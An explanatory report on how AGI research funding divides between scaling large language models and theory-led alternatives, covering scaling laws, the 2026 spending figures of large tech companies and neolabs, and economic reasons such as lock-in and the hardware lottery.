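# Funding the path to artificial general intelligence: scaling language models or starting from a theory of intelligence

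## What is the difference between scaling and starting from first principles?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. The companies spending the most on AGI build large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text and then refined into products such as ChatGPT or Claude. They rely mainly on scaling, which means making the models larger and training them on more data with more computing power, because engineers have so far been able to predict how much this improves the models. Other researchers expect general intelligence to need a different design. A few of them want to start from first principles, which in this debate means beginning with an explicit theory of what intelligence is and deriving the machine from it.

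Abandoning LLMs and starting from a theory of intelligence are separate decisions. A team can abandon LLMs on a hunch that some other architecture is better, without having a theory of intelligence. A team could also have a theory of intelligence and conclude from it that text prediction is the right thing to scale.

### What counts as general intelligence

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of AGI, and the definitions they propose measure different things. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, according to Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task a human can. In 2019 François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills,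 given its prior knowledge and amount of experience. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he reasoned that a system with enough training data can become skilled at a benchmark without any general capacity to reason. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both Hassabis's definition and Chollet's, arguing in part that human cognition is itself too specialised to serve as the model of generality.

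*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, each worth a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the totals are out of date, but the zeros have a structural cause, since developers stop changing an LLM's parameters once training ends.

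Much of the disagreement about routes to AGI depends on how it is defined. Under the economic standard, it does not matter how a system acquired its skill, so an LLM trained on most of the internet can qualify, whereas Chollet's standard counts that training against it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found both positions among specialists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with the first LLMs, since people could ask them an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early proponent of the term, expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a human and to have read far less.

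When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a player must work out without instructions, Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, did not call either result AGI, because the benchmark's closed and deterministic puzzles leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. According to Infobae, people who say that AI has reached human level are usually thinking of supervised,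 well-specified tasks, while people who deny it are usually thinking of a system that could work unsupervised.

### How developers train a language model

Developers first gather a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the actual next token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens in a stage called pretraining. By the end, the network has learned grammar and a good deal about the world, because predicting text well requires both.

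Pretraining produces a model that predicts text. Developers turn this model into an assistant with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. At first, people supplied most of the rewards by marking the answers they liked, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. Developers now rely increasingly on rewards that a computer can verify. The model attempts a programming task or a mathematical proof, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Transformer credits this technique with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but adds that most of what a model knows still comes from pretraining. After training, developers freeze the model's parameters. The released model can use information a user gives it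 during a conversation, but the conversation does not change its parameters. Researchers who want models to keep learning after release, and to retain what they learn, call this missing ability continual learning.

The usual measure of effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 6ND for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text.

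### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the smallest with about 70 million parameters and the largest with more than 16 billion, and fitted this formula to the results:

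L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Lower is better.
- E is the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable.
- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the error that comes from the model's limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the error that comes from limited training.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments.

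More spending can shrink the second and third terms, which are reducible, but not E. The table shows the effect of multiplying both the parameters and the data of Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result, by ten. It uses later, corrected constants from Epoch AI, a research organisation.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the parameters and data |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 70 billion | 700 billion |
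| Training tokens, D | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Training compute, 6ND | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Size term, A/N^α | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Loss, L | 1.974 | 1.886 |

Compute rises a hundredfold, because it is the product of two quantities that each rise tenfold. The size term falls to about 45% of its former value and the data term to about 43%. The total loss falls by only 4 or 5%, since E makes up most of it. The importance of that drop depends on how it changes the model's abilities, which the formula does not measure. *Will scaling work?* (2023), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, presents the disagreement as a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic objects that nobody cares about next-token error for its own sake, and the believer answers that scores on a broad range of benchmarks have risen with scale. Patel himself gave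 a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would reach AGI by 2040.

The fit is now mainly of historical interest, but its main practical finding has lasted. Before 2022, developers followed an earlier analysis and put most of any extra compute into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The researchers acknowledged that they had compared only two large models, and they saw signs that the curve bends at high compute budgets.

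The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published turned out to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) reconstructed 240 data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again, getting a data exponent β of 0.366 instead of the original 0.285. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the way Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla, while the new ones gave about 20. The original team confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later found that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter holds even with sizeable errors in the parameter counts.

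Developers now often break that rule on purpose. They train small models far past the optimum because small models are cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

### The Bitter Lesson

Advocates of scaling often appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The essay argues from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, outdoing methods that encoded human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that built-in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies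 the researcher, but progress then flattens and a method that can use more computation overtakes it.

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* does not mention LLMs. It names search and learning as the two general methods, and Sutton has since said that LLMs fit his lesson only in part. In an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he granted that they use massive computation but said they are also a way of putting in large amounts of human knowledge, since their training text records what people said and did. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. Patel replied that an LLM could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. He has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents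 that learn continuously, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, so he now has a stake in the forecast.

Sutton's essay applies more to some theory-led work than to the rest. He criticizes researchers who build into their systems the way people seem to think, such as fixed concepts of space or objects. He wants them to build in only methods by which a system can discover such things for itself, and a theory of learning could produce such a method. His evidence comes from a handful of fields that he selected, and vision supports his argument less clearly than the others, because the networks that succeeded there kept convolution, an assumption about images that people had built in.

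### A ladder of routes

One can rank the routes to AGI by how much theory comes before the building.

| Route | What the builders start from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaled LLMs | A fitted curve and engineering experience | GPT-6 Astra |
| 2. LLMs with added parts | A diagnosis of something the LLM lacks | An LLM joined to a system for symbolic reasoning |
| 3. New learning objectives or architectures | A claim about how a machine ought to learn | World models; reinforcement learning without human text |
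| 4. Brain-derived designs | Findings about neural circuits and how they learn | Networks modelled on the cortex |
| 5. Designs from a formal definition | A mathematical statement of what intelligence is | Approximations of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent |

On the second rung, the start-up Unreasonable Labs wants to couple an LLM to a graph of concepts that can change after training, because its founder, Yuan Cao, thinks fixed parameters keep an LLM from producing truly new ideas. The better-known departures are on the third rung. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, favours an architecture that compresses its observations into an abstract summary and makes its predictions in that form, without reconstructing every word or pixel. He hopes to use it to build world models, which are learned models of how an environment changes, including in response to actions.

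A first-principles programme abandons the LLM and derives its design from a stated theory of intelligence. Work on the fifth rung qualifies by definition, but on lower rungs it depends on the programme. Sutton's work, for example, sits on the third rung but has a theory. He defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition he takes from the computer scientist John McCarthy, and he builds his account of learning on a continuous stream of sensation, action and reward. A fair test is whether the builders would have to change the design if the theory turned out to be false. Brain-derived work is also hard to place because an idea can be used in engineering before anyone finds it in the brain. Transformer notes that Sutton and Andrew Barto described one learning algorithm mathematically in the 1980s, years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine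 system uses it.

Computing power does not distinguish these approaches. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, believes the field has returned to an age of research, but "with big computers". World models also need far more data than they have had so far, and the most suitable video, of people doing ordinary tasks, is harder to get than text. Some start-ups pay people to film their housework with head-mounted cameras.

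The LLM companies also improve their algorithms as well as buying more chips. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended a different balance of model size and data, which required no extra hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this change cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for much larger ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is another algorithmic advance. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer to study new architectures. He helped invent the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. Hassabis, whose company trains some of the largest models, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

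## How are money and computing power divided between the two?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital expenditure, or lasting assets, in 2026. Most of this spending now goes on data centres and chips. The closest figure to a total for the other side covers neolabs, which are recent, privately funded AI companies that put long-term research before products. The Economist counted 29 neolabs that had raised $23 billion in two years, as Singh reported in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* in October 2026. That averages $11.5 billion a year, about 1.6% of the four large companies' planned spending for 2026.

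The 1.6% figure is a poor measure of the split between scaling and its alternatives. Some neolabs build LLMs, and excluding them lowers the share. Most of the capital expenditure pays for serving customers, and comparing research budgets instead makes the share much larger.

### What the large companies are spending

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) collected the spending plans that each company gave investors during the year. He is a consultant who tracks these figures on his blog.

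| Company | October plan for 2026, in billions of dollars | January plan for 2026, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 200 |
| Google | 195–205 | 175–185 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) |
| Meta | 135–145 | 115–135 |
| All four | 720–740 | More than 630 |

Microsoft had raised its plan to $175 billion by July, then cut it slightly in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Together the four companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than in the same months of 2025. That was also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level.

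The Financial Times gives a slightly lower figure for the quarter, $207 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Amazon seems to account for the difference. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon is $78.7 billion, compared with the Financial Times's $75.8 billion, because he includes finance leases, long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases.

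Most of these companies can no longer pay for the building work out of current earnings. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* adds Oracle to the group and finds that the five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter. Their businesses brought in $31.8 billion less cash than that, and Microsoft was the only one of the five that earned enough to pay for its own investment. The five sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That is more than nine times what The Economist's 29 neolabs had raised in two years.

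Spending will probably rise again in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, and LaC News24 reports that Bank of America's estimate goes as high as $1,163 billion. Google alone has promised its suppliers $924 billion in future purchases. But in a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS.

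The four-company total leaves out some large builders. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua. Adding all of that to the total would lower the neolabs' share from 1.6% to 1.4%.

OpenAI's plans are harder to add. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and OpenAI later gave investors a lower target, reportedly about $600 billion by 2030. But OpenAI rents much of its computing power from companies that build data centres, including Microsoft and Oracle, so adding its commitments to their capital expenditure would count many of the same buildings twice. The same problem applies to the money Anthropic, the developer of Claude, raised when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, since Anthropic also rents from the large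 cloud companies.

### What the neolabs have raised

Estimates of neolab funding vary about eightfold. The venture capital firm Leonis Capital counted 119 neolabs that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). The investor VC Cafe listed ten neolabs whose latest large rounds totaled about $11.6 billion, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*.

The Economist's and Leonis Capital's totals both average about $790 million per company, but they cover different numbers of companies. Leonis Capital's list includes robotics and scientific AI companies as well as those that train general models, and it covers a somewhat longer period.

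None of the three counts groups companies by method. A company is a neolab because of how it is financed and how long it will wait for a product, so a neolab can be on any rung of the ladder in the previous section. The next table shows where the main neolabs with a reported sum fall on that ladder.

| Company | Money reported | Date | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | $8 billion in total, including $5 billion from Nvidia | 2024 to July 2026 | Unknown, because its method is secret |
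| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | 2025 and March 2026 | 1, scaled LLMs |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | December 2026 | Unclear |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million, then $1 billion | January and October 2026 | 3, provisionally |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | March 2026 | 3, new objectives or architectures |
| Mirendil | $200 million | June 2026 | Unclear |

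SSI, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, matters most to the total because its $8 billion is more than a third of The Economist's $23 billion. NVIDIA (2026) announced its investment in July without giving the amount. *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) attributes the $5 billion figure to one anonymous person briefed on the deal. NVIDIA's announcement mentions a "new research direction" but does not describe it. SSI could be working on a better way to train LLMs or on something unrelated to them. Nobody outside the company and its investors can tell which, so its funding cannot count as evidence that investors are paying for an alternative to LLMs.

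Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, belongs more clearly on the language-model side. Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026) describes its first models as systems that take in sound, text and video continuously and answer in near real time, which is a new way of using large models rather than an alternative to them. In September 2026 the company was in talks to raise more money, and reports a few days apart gave very different amounts. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* put the amount at $1 billion or more, while Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, gives $5 billion to $6 billion. The table omits both figures because the round was not complete.

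Flapping Airplanes wants to train models on far less data. Its October round came nine months after its launch, according to UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The investment firm GV, one of its backers, writes in *Better Wings* that the team is willing to "build up from first principles". GV argues that a different approach should exist because people learn from much less data than LLMs do, but it states no theory of intelligence from which to derive one. The company is also writing software that keeps graphics chips from standing idle, which would be just as useful for training an ordinary LLM. Its place on the third rung is a guess about where the research will lead.

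AMI Labs is the clearest departure from LLMs in the table. LeCun founded it to build systems that understand the physical world, and Ámbito reports that it raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

Discovery Loop closed its funding round too late for The Economist's count. *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Jeff Dean left Google to start the company and is its chief executive, and that the company says it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops since August. Mirendil also wants AI to speed up research, and both companies are defined more by that goal than by a view of how AI should learn.

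The table leaves out several companies. Reflection AI, which trains open models, belongs with the scaling companies. Ineffable Intelligence, World Labs, Ndea, Keen Technologies, Unreasonable Labs and Flourish, which takes its ideas from the brain, are all looking for something beyond the plain LLM. The calculations below include these companies only so far as The Economist and Leonis Capital counted them.

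Valuations should not be counted as funding, because a higher valuation does not give a company more money to spend. Flapping Airplanes has a reported valuation of $6 billion but has raised $1.18 billion. Leonis Capital compares the pricing of neolabs to an auction for researchers who leave the large companies, in which buyers bid for the founders' reputations because there is no product or revenue to value. A high valuation therefore shows how much investors want a particular team.

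### The ratio and its variants

The Economist's $23 billion, spread over two years, averages $11.5 billion a year. That is 1.58% of $730 billion, the midpoint of the range that the four companies plan to spend. The table repeats this calculation with stricter and looser definitions of the alternative side.

| What counts as the alternative | Money a year | Share of $730 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Every neolab in Leonis Capital's count | About $35 billion | 4.8% |
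| Every neolab in The Economist's count | $11.5 billion | 1.6% |
| The Economist's count without SSI and Thinking Machines Lab | $6.5 billion | 0.9% |
| Flapping Airplanes and AMI Labs, 2026 rounds only | $2.2 billion | 0.3% |
| AMI Labs only | $1 billion | 0.14% |

The 0.9% is an upper limit for The Economist's group, based on the assumptions that SSI and Thinking Machines Lab account for $10 billion of the $23 billion and that every other company on the list is pursuing an alternative to LLMs. The second assumption is certainly too generous, because many neolabs train their own LLMs. The 0.3% is closer to a lower limit, since it covers only two companies. The true share for programmes that depart from LLMs is probably between the two.

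A two-year average might understate a sector that is growing quickly. As a rough check, the 2026 funding rounds in the table of companies add up to about $8.6 billion, or 1.2% of the year's capital expenditure, and $5 billion of that went to SSI. Using only the latest rounds therefore does not change the comparison much.

Programmes with an explicit theory of intelligence are an even smaller group, and which companies belong to it is a matter of judgement. AMI Labs qualifies on a generous reading, because LeCun has a definite view of how a machine ought to learn and the company would have to change its design if he were wrong. A stricter reader would call this a theory of learning, not of intelligence, and no company in the table would then clearly qualify. The share for theory-led programmes is therefore either about 0.14% or too small to measure from these rounds.

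Sutton's Oak Lab has a better claim to an explicit theory than any company in the table, and including its funding, or that of any similar company, would raise the figure. But such omissions would make little difference, because each additional $1 billion a year adds only 0.14 percentage points. Theory-led programmes would together have to raise $7.3 billion a year to reach 1%, which is more than the combined total that AMI Labs, Flapping Airplanes, Discovery Loop, Mirendil and Thinking Machines Lab have reported raising.

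### Why research budgets are the fairer comparison

Some of the $730 billion is unrelated to AI, because Amazon also builds warehouses and delivery networks. By Fitzgerald's dollar figures, Amazon spent $78.7 billion between July and September, of which $51.1 billion, or about 65%, went to its cloud division, AWS. (His text gives 73%, which doesn't match those figures.) If the same proportion held all year, about $77 billion of Amazon's planned spending would fall outside AWS, and excluding it would raise the neolabs' share from 1.6% to 1.8%.

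A much larger part serves customers. Amazon told investors that it is adding capacity because businesses want to run their ordinary software and their AI on its machines, and it expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. Meta says its Muse models take a great deal of computing power to run, and it hopes to make them more than ten times as efficient within a year. Unlike a neolab with no product, a company that answers questions for hundreds of millions of people needs data centres to serve them, even if it stops doing research.

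Accounting makes the mismatch worse. Capital expenditure includes the full price of an asset in the year of purchase, even though the asset is used for years. Google reported that about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest on data centres that should last between seven and forty years. A neolab that raises $1 billion in one month may likewise take several years to spend it.

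It is fairer to compare what each side spends on finding out how to build better systems. Large companies rarely publish that number, but Epoch AI has estimated it for OpenAI in 2024. Of the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI spent on computing power that year, about $5 billion went on research and development and about $2 billion on serving users. Most of the research spending went on experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. These experiments included trial runs at smaller scale, tests of new training methods and models that were never released.

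The $730 billion of capital expenditure is more than 700 times AMI Labs' $1 billion. OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 was five times that $1 billion, or about fifteen times what AMI Labs would spend in a year if it spread the money over three years. The neolabs in The Economist's count raise more than twice as much in a year as OpenAI spent on research computing that year.

These ratios understate the funding gap between the large companies and the alternatives for two reasons. First, OpenAI's $5 billion covers only computing power, whereas a neolab has to pay for researchers and rent from the same funds. Second, the $5 billion is one company's budget from two years ago. Google, Anthropic and Meta have their own research budgets, and the whole industry has grown quickly since 2024. An up-to-date total for all the large companies would restore much of the gap, though probably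 not to anywhere near 700 to one.

The neolab counts also leave out alternative research inside the large companies, which use some of their experimental computing to test new designs, as OpenAI's hiring of Shazeer suggests. No company has published how much it spends on this. By this estimate, if a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 had gone to designs other than today's LLMs, the amount would have been $500 million, half of AMI Labs' funding round. The tenth is only an illustration, but a modest programme inside a large company could spend as much as a well-funded start-up without appearing in any funding total.

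Computing power is even harder to divide than money. The two largest commitments to neolabs both involve Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced in March that it would install at least one gigawatt of them, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, starting early in 2027. SSI expects its deal to increase its computing power tenfold, but neither party to the deal has said how much it has now. Thinking Machines develops large models and SSI keeps its method secret, so neither commitment can definitely be counted toward the alternative side.

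The alternatives probably have a smaller share of computing power than of money. Leonis Capital notes that neolabs spend what they raise on computing and researchers' pay, and good researchers are expensive. The large companies' capital expenditure excludes research salaries and goes mainly to chips and the buildings that house them. These companies also build at a scale that lowers the price of each unit of computing.

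### Announced money and money received

The Financial Times has pointed out that investors may pay an announced funding round in stages or tie it to infrastructure. In a staged round, the company receives part of the money at once and the rest later, sometimes only after it meets agreed targets. When a round is tied to infrastructure, the company has to spend part of the money on particular chips or data centres, and may receive some of the investment as computing power instead of cash. In either case, the founders have less to spend freely on research than the announced total.

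In its deals with SSI and Thinking Machines Lab, Nvidia invests in laboratories that will use its chips. The terms are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $5 billion for SSI will return to Nvidia as payment for computing. Without that $5 billion, The Economist's total would fall to $18 billion and the neolabs' share of capital expenditure to 1.2%.

Investors call this arrangement circular financing, and it leaves neolabs vulnerable if one supplier runs into trouble. Nvidia has also invested in Flapping Airplanes, and AMD, the second-largest maker of AI chips, faces similar complaints about investing in its own customers. In November 2026 Nvidia's board dismissed Huang, its chief executive, and then reinstated him. While he was gone, one investor worried that Nvidia's investments in AI start-ups might fall to zero, according to Newcomer's *VC Funding Keeps Flowing*. A neolab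 that expects a second payment from its chip supplier may therefore lose its funding and computing power at once, regardless of its research results.

Promised money for data centres can also fail to arrive. In August 2026, large investment firms promised about $500 billion in data-centre loans, but by November they had paid out none of it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Newcomer's *After Anthropic Euphoria, Nvidia, AMD & the Broader Market*. This affects borrowers who depend on outside lenders more than the four companies in the ratio, which had already spent over $515 billion of their 2026 budgets by the end of September. Most of the doubt about whether announced money will arrive therefore concerns the neolabs.

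## Why does most of the money go to scaling?

Customer demand explains much of what the large companies spend, but not why research budgets also favour LLMs. Part of the reason is that investors can estimate what they will gain from scaling. LLMs also attract funding because companies already use them, existing chips suit them, and rivals have reasons to choose similar projects.

### Predictable returns

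A developer can use a scaling law to estimate the error of a much larger model before paying for it, but an investor in an untested design has no scaling law to use. According to *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026), the precision of these estimates makes expensive development decisions more tractable.

Suppose an investor can spend $1 billion on scaling, which will almost certainly return $1.5 billion, or on an alternative, which has a 2% chance of returning $50 billion and otherwise returns nothing. The alternative's expected return is $1 billion, so the investor chooses scaling. The investor would choose the alternative if its chance of success were above 3%, because its expected return would then exceed $1.5 billion.

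Nobody can estimate the chance of building general intelligence from a new design precisely enough to tell 2% from 3%. Few teams have tried this, so there is no record of how often such attempts succeed. One investor can reasonably say 2% and another 4%, without the data to settle who is closer.

Delay raises the threshold. If the $50 billion arrived ten years after the $1.5 billion, an investor who discounts future money at 10% a year would value it at about $19 billion, so the alternative would need a chance of almost 8%.

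Spreading the money over many ideas reduces the risk but does not change the expected return. A fund could put $20 million into each of fifty unrelated ideas, each with a 2% chance of returning $1 billion. Its expected return would still be $1 billion, less than scaling offers. If each idea had a 4% chance, the fund would expect $2 billion, and the chance of losing everything would be 13%, compared with 96% if it backed only one idea. This may be why venture funds back ideas that a company would not stake its research budget on.

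The example makes scaling look better than it is, because a scaling law predicts a model's error, not the revenue it will earn. Published test results can also be better than the results customers get. Emadi notes that many studies count a question as solved if any of, say, 100 attempts is correct, whereas a customer gets one answer.

A scaling law also applies only to a particular family of models, trained on certain data with a certain method. Researchers hold these fixed to get a clean curve, so the curve does not measure the return from changing them. Emadi's review compares ways of spending money on LLM systems, but the point extends to other designs. A good curve for LLMs shows that more computing power improves LLMs, but not whether the same money would achieve more elsewhere.

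There is less evidence that investors actually reason this way. GV, which backs Flapping Airplanes, says the prevailing view in the large laboratories is that AGI is "strictly an economic equation", with computing power and data on one side and intelligence on the other. But GV is promoting an alternative, so it has an interest in making the majority sound dogmatic.

### How an early lead can become permanent

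A small early advantage can grow if a technology improves as more people use it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models this process. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer chooses whichever is worth more to them at that moment, based on their own preference and the benefit from earlier adoptions.

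A buyer who prefers B will nevertheless choose A when A's lead is large enough. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the condition:

n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s

- n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology.
- b and a are the values that this buyer places on B and A before anyone has adopted either.
- s is the value that each adoption adds to a technology.

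Suppose that b is 20, a is 11 and s is 2. The right-hand side is 4.5, so once A leads by five adopters, even people who prefer B choose A, and its lead grows with every arrival. If people who prefer A prefer it just as strongly, B wins in the same way once it leads by five. Until one of them leads by five, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, so the order in which people happen to arrive decides which one wins. A has a 50% chance of winning when the two are level, 60% when it is one ahead and 80% when it is three ahead.

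An earlier version of the model, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), includes a simpler case that is closer to the position of an immature AI design. All buyers have the same preferences, and B starts worse than A but improves faster. In the table, which uses invented numbers, A starts at 10 and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 8 and would gain 3.

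| Adopters of A so far | Value of A to the next buyer | Value of B to the next buyer | Value B would have had with the same number of adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| 5 | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| 10 | 20 | 8 | 38 |

Every buyer chooses A. The first ten buyers receive a total value of 145, but they would have received 215 if they had all chosen B. A subsidy of slightly more than 2 would have persuaded the first buyer to choose B, and the second would then have preferred B without a subsidy. After ten buyers have chosen A, the subsidy would have to exceed 12. If AI research works like this, funding an alternative becomes more expensive the longer its backers wait.

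In AI, the adopters are research groups and companies. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) describes a similar feedback in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Once suitable chips made deep learning practical, it attracted investment in more data and computing infrastructure, which strengthened it further. Companies also sponsor free deep learning software, which makes the method easier for the next group to adopt. Expectations can add to the effect, since an engineer who expects everyone to use LLMs has a reason to learn about them first.

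Arthur assumes in his model that nobody owns either technology and that each buyer considers only the value available now. But in AI, a wealthy investor who expected to own B's later profits could pay for its early losses. Lock-in can also be avoided if the benefits of further adoption run out, because both technologies can then survive.

His historical cases show how hard it is to prove lock-in. Petrol cars gained a decisive lead over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel, but this was an engineering estimate that no manufacturer had proved in the market. An essay on path dependence published by FindLaw points out that a claim of lock-in requires a better alternative that the market shut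 out. Nobody has shown that such an alternative to LLMs exists, but increasing returns would draw money to LLMs whether or not they were the best route to AGI.

### Chips that suit some ideas better than others

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, including backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each connection in a network. But most of the field did not accept deep networks as promising until about three decades after the key ideas appeared.

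Hooker attributes much of the delay to ordinary processors (CPUs), which handle complicated instructions one after another and fetch data from memory through a single channel. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which involves many simple calculations that can run at the same time. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, could run them that way. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

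The available tools used to favour hand-written rules over neural networks. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers wrote explicit rules and facts for machines to reason with. The field's two main programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited that approach and were awkward for neural networks.

Hooker argues that specialised AI chips now make it more expensive to depart from the mainstream. Capsule networks, for example, are an image-recognition design intended to better handle rotated objects and the relation of parts to wholes. They run reasonably well on CPUs but much worse on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which are optimised for the multiplications in standard networks. This does not show that capsule networks would have beaten standard networks on better hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on machines that nobody built.

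Designing a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years at the time of her essay. A neolab that raised a billion dollars could afford that, but it would have to choose its chip before it knew whether its theory worked. Chip makers also want a use that will last at least three years, so they mostly design for models that companies already sell.

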